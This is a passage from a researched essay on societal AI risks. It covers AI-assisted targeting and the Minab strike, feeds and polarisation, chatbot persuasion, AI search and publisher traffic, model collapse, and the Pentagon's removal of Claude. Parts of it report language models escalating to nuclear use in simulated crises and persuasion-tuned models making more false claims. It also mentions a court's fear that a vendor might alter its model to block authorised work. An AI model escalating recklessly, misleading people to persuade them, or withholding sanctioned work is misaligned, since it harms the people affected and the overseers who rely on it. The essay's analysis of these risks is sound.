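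The count of 1,000 is also ambiguous. Kane and Chaudhry use it for targets the system generated, whereas CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* uses it for targets US forces struck. The difference between the number generated and the number struck would indicate how often people rejected the system's proposals. If both were about 1,000, staff rejected very few, but the reports may be describing the same round number in different ways.

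A pace of a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, does not by itself prove that the review was superficial, because many people share the work. Spending half an hour on each target would take 500 hours of work a day, which about 63 people could do in eight-hour shifts. A large command could find that many people.

Part of Maven's appeal is that it saves staff. In 2024 Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that a US Army corps using Maven in exercises had roughly matched the efficiency of a targeting cell from the Iraq invasion, with about 20 people instead of some 2,000. Twenty people on eight-hour shifts have 160 hours a day between them, which leaves less than ten minutes for each of 1,000 targets. An army's budget and orders determine whether it uses the time that software saves to check targets more carefully or to strike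 more of them with fewer people.

Kane and Chaudhry, who favour wider military use of AI, worry about testing. A Pentagon strategy from January 2026 requires the department to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release. One round of tests could cover years of use for older military AI, but language models change too often for that. A presidential memorandum in June made the reliability of AI one of its four pillars but assigned no office or funding to ensure it. Kane and Chaudhry expect rushed testing to undermine adoption, because officers who do not know how a model fails may come to distrust it and work around it.

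### What is known about the Minab strike

On the first day of the campaign, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported that 157 people died, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, also counts at least 157 dead, and at least 95 wounded. Some other counts are higher.

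The school had once been part of a military base. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a preliminary assessment by Central Command, which found that US intelligence maps did not show that the site had been converted to civilian use. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes press reports that intelligence databases were flawed and that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. If those reports are right, the United States already had the correct information.

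In March, officials and anonymous sources mostly played down AI's role. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and people who spoke to Semafor blamed humans (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). The Washington Post (2026) reported that the target list probably contained an intelligence error.

Later reporting described a larger role for Maven. According to EconoTimes, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and that Maven recommended it among the sites for the first day. Some Central Command staff put too much confidence in Maven's recommendations. The system had also cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked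 this to staff cuts and decisions about the specialists' role. A summary of the same investigation in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, *Bloomberg* (2026), adds that satellite images had not been updated in time.

These accounts can all be true if people left an old label in place, Maven passed it on as a recommendation, and some of the staff who should have checked the recommendation trusted it instead. Such trust would be the kind of automation bias found in experiments, but the evidence for it at Minab comes from anonymous sources.

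A slower process would not necessarily have spared the school at Minab. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had the wrong location for its intended target and military databases did not show where the embassy was. Lawfare cites a US strike in Afghanistan in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and argues that the Pentagon's practices, not the presence of AI, were at fault at Minab.

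The Pentagon could help settle the matter by disclosing who reviewed the site, how long they spent on it and which images they saw. It had not published its findings by 23 October, when the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. His view is consistent with Bloomberg's account of a human decision informed by Maven. Investigators had submitted findings to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent, and an official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of the process.

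Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking only whether AI mistook the school for a military site is too narrow, because AI is one part of a wider targeting system. The reports support this view. Updating the database, restoring the civilian-harm team or requiring a recent photograph might each have prevented the attack, even if the AI were no more accurate.

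Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September raised a similar concern, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI supports (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This was expert opinion, but the account of Minab that Vedomosti published four days later gave it some support.

### The military case, accuracy and civilian harm

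Supporters argue that people also die when commanders act slowly or lack information. Chatham House lists better awareness of the battlefield, faster sharing of information and better-informed decisions among the possible benefits of AI. A mobile missile launcher may fire before staff can agree to attack it, and a commander who has to search several databases may overlook a warning in one of them. Bode adds that armies collect more data than people can review, and that Japan and Britain, among others, struggle to recruit and keep personnel.

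Better software might also have protected the school. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope to check targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancy to a person. This is a sensible use of AI, because a computer can compare thousands of sites without fatigue affecting the results. The check would help only if the public map were right and somebody had time to investigate the discrepancies.

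Public figures on accuracy are old and cover only part of the targeting process. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, and fewer than 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Later versions may do much better. The figures also measure only object recognition in images, whereas the reported error at Minab was an outdated record. A system that identified every building correctly could still recommend striking a former base if nobody had recorded that it was now a school.

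A more accurate system can still do more total harm if it greatly increases the number of attacks, a danger that Semafor raises. Suppose an army attacks 200 sites and 2 per cent of the attacks are mistakes, or four in all. If new software halves the error rate to 1 per cent but lets the army attack 1,000 sites, the number of mistakes rises to ten. Defenders of the software could answer that a faster campaign may end the war sooner and save lives overall.

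Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, praised Maven for helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That figure measures output, but judging the effect on civilians would also require knowing how many of the targets were wrong, how many people died in those mistaken strikes, and how both numbers compare with similar campaigns that did not use Maven.

In Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration*, Anisha Mohammed, an Oxford undergraduate, argues that speed changes military decisions more than autonomy does. Like Amoroso and colleagues, Mohammed wants built-in delays before especially risky decisions, and would add independent teams to challenge the software's recommendations. A delay could be disastrous when a missile launcher is about to move, but it usually does less harm when the target is a fixed site like the Minab school, whose old label had been wrong for years.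 Armies could therefore require slower checks for fixed sites and allow faster approval for targets that may escape or attack.

### Agency spread between people and machines

It is hard to name the person who chose to attack the school. Someone wrote the original label, others failed to update it, engineers designed how Maven makes recommendations, and officers approved the list. Bode uses the term "distributed agency" for cases like this, where the ability to choose and act arises from the interaction between people and machines and does not belong wholly to either.

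Bode places these interactions on a spectrum, from those where people keep most of their freedom to decide to those where the machine's output largely settles the matter. Time pressure increases the machine's influence. Operators of some air-defence systems formally decide whether to fire, but they have only seconds to do so, which rules out serious deliberation. Large quantities of data have a similar effect, because officers cannot examine the material themselves.

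Habits can then become standards. If officers regularly approve recommendations after two minutes, a two-minute review comes to seem normal without any government adopting it as policy. Bode warns that such practices can establish what counts as appropriate "from the bottom up" when no formal rule exists.

Bode wants armies to map where their systems lie on the spectrum, decide which cases are acceptable and write guidelines accordingly. The spectrum has no unit of measurement, but an army could record how many targets the software proposed first, how long people spent on each and how often they rejected one. Bode suggests that machine influence may matter less when systems process data than when they nominate targets. The reported mistake at Minab began as an ordinary database entry, which is a reason for caution about that distinction.

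Distributed agency describes how a decision came about, but courts and armies still have to decide what each person owed. Critics might worry that spreading agency so widely lets everyone escape blame, yet someone who approved a site without looking at a recent image and someone who cut the team that would have looked may each have failed in a different duty. Bode recognises that the law needs people it can hold responsible, and fears that the officer who gives final approval will become the "moral crumple zone" that Elish described.

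### Advice on whether to go to war

AI may also influence the decision to start a war, which political leaders usually make. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) describes several levels at which this could happen. Software might find vehicles in an image, detect patterns in troop movements, or set out scenarios and recommend what to do. A president who never uses AI could still receive a briefing that depends on it at every level.

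Müller and colleagues focus on "integrators", the project managers, engineers, lawyers and others who fit a system into an organisation. Developers may not know how an army will use their product, as the remark by Anthropic's chief executive illustrates, and leaders may not know what the product can do. Integrators have to connect the two groups. For Maven, an integrator might insist that the system show the date of the latest photograph of every site it recommends.

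One of their examples, which involves no AI, is a 2025 group chat on the messaging app Signal in which senior US officials discussed an attack on Yemen. They accidentally included a journalist because an official's phone had stored the journalist's number under another contact's name. The app's encryption worked, but nobody had made sure that the app and the phone were suitable for secret military planning.

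Müller and colleagues argue that advice on going to war is especially hard to check afterwards. If a government strikes first because an AI system classified troop movements as preparation for an attack, nobody can find out whether the attack would have come. A failure of encryption can be easier to detect, because an enemy may act on a message it has read.

No one can observe the course of history that a war prevented, but people can sometimes check the claims behind the decision to fight. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, inspectors found no stockpiles of the banned weapons that the US government had cited as a reason for war. A government could record its AI system's assessments of an adversary's plans and compare them with captured documents or later testimony. This evidence might take years to appear, and by then the government would probably be using a different model. Corrective feedback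 is therefore likely to be weaker for decisions about war than for targeting, where a mistake leaves visible damage.

### Language models in simulated crises

Some evidence comes from simulations rather than real wars. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight fictional countries for 14 turns. Every turn, each country's model chose from 27 types of action, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. Each simulation began with a calm world, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now long out of date.

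Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models for *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders of nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or fully gave in to its opponent, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

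GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when told the game would end at a set turn. Some escalations were accidents, because Payne's rules could randomly raise an action above the level the model had chosen.

Such results do not predict how often real leaders would use nuclear weapons. The models had no families, voters or cities to lose, and each made the final decisions for its side in the game. A real leader hears from generals, diplomats, lawyers and allies who disagree. Max Lamparth and colleagues examined part of this difference by comparing models with 214 national security experts, who played a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but could be more aggressive, and the team members the models simulated agreed with one another too easily.

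Models could still influence leaders as advisers. In 2025, researchers led by Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gave seven models 400 foreign-policy scenarios. The recommendations varied between models and were often more escalatory for the United States and Britain than for China and Russia. If the same holds for newer models, a ministry could change the advice its leaders receive by changing supplier. And if a model that never concedes in a game also omits concessions from the options it lists, a leader may never consider them.

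Measuring that influence requires human staffs. Armies already run wargames, and they could randomly assign some teams to receive AI advice and others to work without it. Green and Chen's formula for the influence of risk scores would apply. Suppose teams without advice choose an average response of 4 on a scale from 0 (concede) to 10 (all-out attack), the AI recommends 8, and teams that see its recommendation choose an average of 5. The influence is (5 − 4) ÷ (8 − 4), or 0.25, which means the advice moved the teams a quarter of the way towards the recommendation. Repeating the game with less time would show whether haste increases the influence.

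## Does AI weaken the information that societies rely on?

Much of what the public knows about Robodebt, the Dutch benefits scandal and the Minab strike comes from journalists. If AI makes reliable information scarcer, or makes people less willing to believe it, similar mistakes could last longer. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, years of disinformation leave people too divided to restore order after an attack.

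Debates about this question often treat four processes as one. Social media feeds may rank posts in a way that turns people against one another. Chatbots may talk people into false beliefs. AI answers may draw readers away from the websites that produce information. And AI models may get worse as they train on text that other models generated.

### Feed algorithms and polarisation

Kilian's social media example reflects a common belief that algorithms gradually pull users towards extreme content. Most experiments test the related idea of affective polarisation, which is hostility towards supporters of the other party. Participants usually rate those supporters on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

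During the 2020 US election, Meta worked with academics to change the feeds of users who agreed to take part. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users for three months. One group got 36 per cent of its content from friends, pages and groups that shared its politics, compared with 54 per cent in the control group. The change reduced the uncivil language people saw but had no detectable effect on eight measures of political attitudes.

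A companion experiment, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), replaced some users' algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with feeds that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Meta made 63 emergency changes to its news feed during the experiment, so the control group was not using the ordinary algorithm.

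*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports two experiments on X, run without the platform's cooperation. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds, using a language model to flag posts that expressed several hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence. After a week with fewer of these posts, people felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than the control group did. In the parallel experiment, people who saw more of them felt 2.5 degrees cooler.

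Piccardi and colleagues compare this to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation, but the estimate is imprecise. The effect of seeing fewer hostile posts could plausibly be as small as 0.15 degrees.

The results differ from those of 2020 partly because the researchers changed different things. Nyhan and colleagues reduced all posts from like-minded sources, even holiday photographs, and political posts made up only about 7 per cent of the typical Facebook feed. In the X experiment, about a third of the posts people saw were political, and the extension selected the hostile ones.

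The Facebook experiment could also have missed a small effect. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, randomly assigned 9,386 people to their ordinary feeds or one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, so the two results are compatible.

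Turning off a feed algorithm may not undo its earlier effects. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that assigned 4,965 X users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved towards conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations, but those who switched the other way did not move back. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm leads people to follow activists, whose posts keep appearing after the algorithm is off. However, the two groups had used different feeds before the experiment, so they may have differed in other ways.

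Neither switch changed affective polarisation. But the algorithmic feed showed 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed. That reduction may matter more for noticing government mistakes than a small change in how warmly supporters of different parties feel about each other.

### Persuasion and accuracy

A chatbot can argue with each person directly, unlike a feed, which selects from what other people have written. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK discussed politics with one of 19 language models, across 707 issues. Each model argued for a set position, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after. The average conversation moved people 9.4 points further toward that position than the control condition did.

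Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added only 0.4 points on average. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Extra training for persuasion also increased it, particularly with open models. In one method, a second model chose the most promising of at least 12 draft replies.

The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7 per cent, or about 6.6, were inaccurate. The average across the study was 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16.0 per cent, or about 0.9, were inaccurate.

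The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not persuade more people. A company could therefore aim for a model that is both persuasive and accurate, but training only for persuasion risks making the model less accurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with, among others, debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. AI moved people's views 4.6 points further than these debaters did, even though the debaters had helped choose the issues and spent about eight hours on paid preparation. AI's advantage over coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited its messages to the length and speed of human ones.

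Participants were also poor judges of accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied.

Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, however, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few voters would give an unknown chatbot that much time without payment. Rival campaigns can also use the same tools. A person who talks to one assistant every day might be easier to influence, but neither study tested this.

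### AI answers in place of visits to sources

Google's AI Overviews put a generated summary above the search results. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed 900 Americans through 68,879 searches in 2025. They clicked on a result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with an overview and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. Overviews may appear more often for simple questions that need no further reading, so this comparison does not prove that they reduce clicks.

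A randomised experiment gives stronger evidence. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 people and used a browser extension to hide the overviews from some of them for two weeks. On searches that triggered an overview, people who could see it clicked on 0.38 ordinary results per search, 38 per cent fewer than the 0.61 for people who could not. Seeing the overviews did not make people search more or feel more satisfied. Agarwal and Sen also report, in *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, that people who still clicked through did not spend more time on the sites they reached.

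Chatbots send even fewer people to outside sites. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) reports that people in its US data visited another website in 5.4 per cent of ChatGPT sessions and with 31.1 per cent of Google queries. Many ChatGPT sessions need no source, for instance when someone wants help with a letter.

Google search traffic to publishers has fallen much more sharply than their total page views. The University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* reports that Google search traffic to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33 per cent in the year to November 2025. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) gives a similar figure, but reports that publishers' total page views fell by only 6 per cent, which it describes as normal for a year without a major election. The two falls are compatible,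 because a site that gets a fifth of its page views from Google would lose about 7 per cent of the total if that traffic fell by a third.

Wikipedia allows a more careful estimate because the same article often exists in several languages. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared about 500,000 English articles with their German and French versions. Google introduced AI overviews in the United States in May 2024, months before introducing them in most of Europe. Search traffic to the English articles fell by about 5 per cent relative to the others, or roughly 100 million visits a month. Only about 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's readers are in the United States, so the effect on people who saw overviews was probably larger.

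The decline has continued. In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that human page views were about 8 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to the Pew Research Center. The foundation blames AI and fears that fewer visitors will mean fewer volunteers and donors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*.

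There is less evidence about how AI affects the people who produce information. The UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider cut 21 per cent of its staff after its search traffic fell by 55 per cent between April 2022 and April 2025. But the first two of those years were before Google launched AI Overviews in the United States, so AI cannot have caused the whole fall.

The clearest case is Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated in 2024 that activity there had fallen by about 25 per cent within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. By contrast, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study in which Reddit discussions became busier after AI Overviews appeared, perhaps because the overviews often link to Reddit.

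### Models that learn from other models

As people publish more AI-written text, developers may train new models on the output of old ones. Researchers call the resulting decline in quality model collapse.

Suppose 1 per cent of human-written articles about a drug mention a rare side effect, and a developer trains a model on 100 of the articles, chosen at random. On average, one of the 100 will mention the side effect, but there is a 37 per cent chance that none will, in which case the model never learns about it. The model then writes 100 new articles, which mention the side effect about as often as its training articles did, with some random variation. The developer trains the next model only on these new articles.

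The side effect can drop out of the articles in any round, and once it has, it cannot return, because no later model is trained on the human articles. If the process goes on long enough, the side effect disappears in 99 cases out of 100. In the remaining case, it spreads by chance to every article. Real models also introduce their own errors. They tend to lose rare information first, and later their output becomes repetitive or meaningless.

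Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that a small language model degrades when each generation is trained on the previous one's output. A passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits by the ninth generation. Performance declined only slightly when they kept 10 per cent of the original human data in each round.

Their main experiment assumes that developers throw away the old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues added each round's output to the existing data instead, and found that this prevented collapse in models of text, images and molecules. They also worked out the difference exactly for linear regression, a simple statistical method. If E is the error of a model trained only on the original data, and every round produces the same amount of new data, the error after n rounds of training is:

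- E × n, if each round's data replace the old data
- E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), if the data accumulate

| Rounds of training | Error if new data replace old | Error if data accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 E | 1.00 E |
| 2 | 2.00 E | 1.25 E |
| 10 | 10.00 E | 1.55 E |
| 100 | 100.00 E | 1.63 E |

With accumulation, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times E, however many rounds there are. Developers have good reason to keep their old data, so the extreme form of collapse is unlikely. But an archive from 2022 contains no information about a benefits scandal in 2027. Somebody still has to report new events, which makes the loss of visitors to news sites a more serious problem than model collapse.

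### More similar writing and answers

AI could also make people's own writing more alike. For a 2024 paper, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked nearly 300 people to write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories were also more similar to one another.

Whether AI makes people's writing more alike depends on the model. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found that people who wrote essays with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, produced less varied work, but people who used the older GPT-3 did not. In another experiment, with 118 people from India and the United States, AI suggestions pushed Indian participants towards Western styles of writing. Both studies used short tasks, so they cannot show whether people's ideas become more alike over years.

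AI search may also be narrowing the range of answers people see. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) analysed 2.8 million search results and found that AI answers varied less than traditional results and linked to fewer highly credible sources. If an AI search tool gives many people the same wrong answer about whether a benefits office can average their income over a year, fewer of them will come across a page that contradicts it.

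### Effects on correcting mistakes elsewhere

These effects pose a structural risk if they make mistakes in other parts of society harder to correct. For that to happen with news, AI would have to reduce publishers' income, publishers would have to cut back on investigations, and officials' mistakes would have to last longer as a result.

Researchers have good evidence that AI summaries reduce clicks, but the evidence that fewer clicks lead to less reporting is mostly anecdotal. The evidence that less reporting harms the public is better, but it comes from newspapers that closed for other reasons. In *Financing Dies in Darkness?* (2020), Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy found that after a local newspaper closed, the area's public bodies paid 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points more interest on their long-term borrowing. On a debt of $100 million, that is $50,000 to $110,000 a year. They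 attribute the increase to weaker scrutiny of local government.

No study has traced the whole path from AI to an uncorrected error, so the link is still an inference. That inference is reasonable for investigative news but weaker for polarisation, because the measured effects of feeds on hostility are small. Persuasion could matter if an agency used a chatbot to convince people that it had been right to refuse them, since people are bad at spotting false claims. Researchers have not tested this either.

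Noticing a mistake is also only part of correcting it. In the benefits scandals, claimants and lawyers spotted the problem without depending on search traffic, but officials carried on despite their complaints. News organisations probably matter most once people know about a mistake and officials refuse to act.

Even a modest delay could be harmful. In the earlier capacity example, five extra years were enough to make the imaginary agency fail. Researchers could look for such delays by measuring how long it takes to correct a public system after the first complaints, then comparing countries that got AI Overviews early with those that got them later. They would also have to account for the ways AI speeds up correction, for example by helping a journalist search thousands of appeal decisions for a pattern.

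### Remedies that do not check every item

No human reviewer could check every post, answer and article, so several remedies work on the system as a whole. Of these, reranking has the best experimental support. The five alternatives that Stray and colleagues tested used language models to sort posts automatically. People spent slightly more time on X with them, which might make platforms more willing to accept the idea. However, polarisation fell only a little, people knew no more about the news, and they reported slightly fewer positive experiences.

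A provenance record is information attached to a file about who made it and how it has been edited. K. J. Kevin Feng and colleagues showed such records to 595 people in the United States and Britain in 2023. The records often made people doubt deceptive images, especially those that combined several pictures. But when a record was incomplete or invalid, some people also stopped believing honest images.

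Provenance records help viewers only if platforms display them. When the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a provenance record to eight platforms in October 2025, only YouTube told viewers that it was not real. The records could also help developers separate human writing from AI output in their training data.

Paying publishers would address their loss of income more directly. Australia passed a law in 2021 that could force large platforms to bargain with news publishers, and more than 30 agreements had been reached by the next year, according to a government review. But platforms can refuse to carry news. Meta blocked it on Facebook and Instagram in Canada in 2023 after a similar law passed, while Google agreed to pay publishers C$100 million a year. These cases show that governments can get money to publishers, but they don't show how much extra reporting the money pays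 for.

Google also plans to let publishers keep their work out of its AI features, starting with tests in the UK. Stronach's *Google AI Overviews slash clicks by 40%* quotes a competition lawyer who objects that the rules include no way for publishers to get paid. Opting out also may not bring readers back. Clicks rose in Agarwal and Sen's experiment when the overviews disappeared completely. If only one newspaper opts out, Google may build the same summary from rival publishers' articles.

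Researchers also need data to find out whether any of this works. The 2020 experiments depended on Meta's cooperation. Browser extensions don't need a platform's cooperation, but the ones in these studies worked only on desktop computers. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to give approved researchers access to data. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access. Shi and colleagues note that the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August 2026, which brings it under the same rules.

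There is no direct evidence yet that giving outsiders access to data makes platforms safer, but it does let them measure harm. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan could estimate Wikipedia's losses because the Wikimedia Foundation publishes monthly figures on how many readers reach each article from search engines.

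## Can embedded AI be withdrawn, and can rivals agree on limits?

Measuring a harm helps only while somebody can still act on the results. In accounts of slow catastrophe, the damage eventually becomes permanent, which can happen because organisations can no longer do without the AI that causes it. In 2026 the US defence secretary ordered the armed forces to remove a language model from their systems, and the country went to war with Iran the next day. These events serve as a natural experiment, letting outsiders observe what they could never have arranged.

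### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's Claude was the first AI model to run on the US military's classified networks. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that the Pentagon became concerned after US forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Anthropic asked Palantir, which supplies the Maven targeting system, whether the operation had used Claude, a question Anthropic has called routine. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, feared that a supplier's safeguards might block the software during the next operation, and the leadership realised that it had no alternative to Claude.

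Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and, in a statement quoted in Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), refused to let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Anthropic replied that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use and that operational decisions belonged to the military. Claude was already helping analysts sort intelligence and identify targets for people to approve, and neither exception covered that work.

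On 27 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave the armed forces six months to stop using its products. No American company had received that label before, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. A 6 March memo set a 180-day limit and allowed exemptions only for critical work with "no viable alternative". A second memo in April restarted the 180 days, which moved the deadline from 2 September to 29 September, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports.

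Estimates of how long the Pentagon would take to replace Claude varied widely. A person close to Palantir told Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that swapping models was simple. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's AI chief expected to need more than a month just to begin. The head of a defence contractor said in Reuters' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026) that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

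The estimates differ because more than the model had to change. People had used Claude's coding tool to build many of Maven's prompts and automated workflows, and Palantir would have to rebuild some of its software. Developers stood to lose agents they had made to search large stores of data. Contractors first had to find out where they were using Claude, which was difficult when it was built into another company's program. Some staff delayed, hoping for a settlement, and others went back to analysing data by hand in Excel.

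The armed forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran while they looked for substitutes. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports Michael's statement on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that Maven had moved "months ago". *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a summary for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, reports that the BBC's sources said Claude remained in use until early October, including for operations against Iran. Both accounts can be true if the last uses were outside Maven. By 12 October the Pentagon had confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

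The removal therefore took a little over seven months, longer than Hegseth had ordered but much shorter than the contractor had estimated. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said it had no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir has a commercial interest in saying so, and nobody has published error rates from before and after the change. Lauren Kahn, who co-wrote the aircraft-recognition study of automation bias, told Scientific American that the risk might rise for a while because people would keep checking for Claude's familiar mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

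### Replacing a supplier and giving up AI

The episode is good evidence against the strongest claims about lock-in to one product, because a very large organisation removed a model its staff considered the best available, even in wartime. Replacement may also be getting faster. An official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the Pentagon had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its release, although that leaves little time to learn how a model fails.

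But the Pentagon replaced Claude with other AI. Sankar listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron. He said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. An army that gave up all such models would need to find those 50 planners again, and nobody in the dispute proposed doing so. Michael concluded that relying on a single model had been a mistake, so he wanted several.

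The dispute also shows that one company's limits can do little when its customer has other suppliers. OpenAI says its contract forbids mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. Critics consider this weaker than what Anthropic asked for, because the limit on weapons depends on rules the government can change.

Courts have disagreed about whether the government may punish a supplier for limiting how its AI is used. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally, though it remained free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). A month later an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, made under a different law. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might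 alter Claude to stop it doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The dissenting judge objected that the law did not cover "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). A bipartisan group of former officials has since asked the court to reconsider (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*).

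### What happens to people's skills

Giving up AI altogether is harder if people have forgotten how to work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of four Polish centres that had introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. Doctors at the centres still did some examinations without it.

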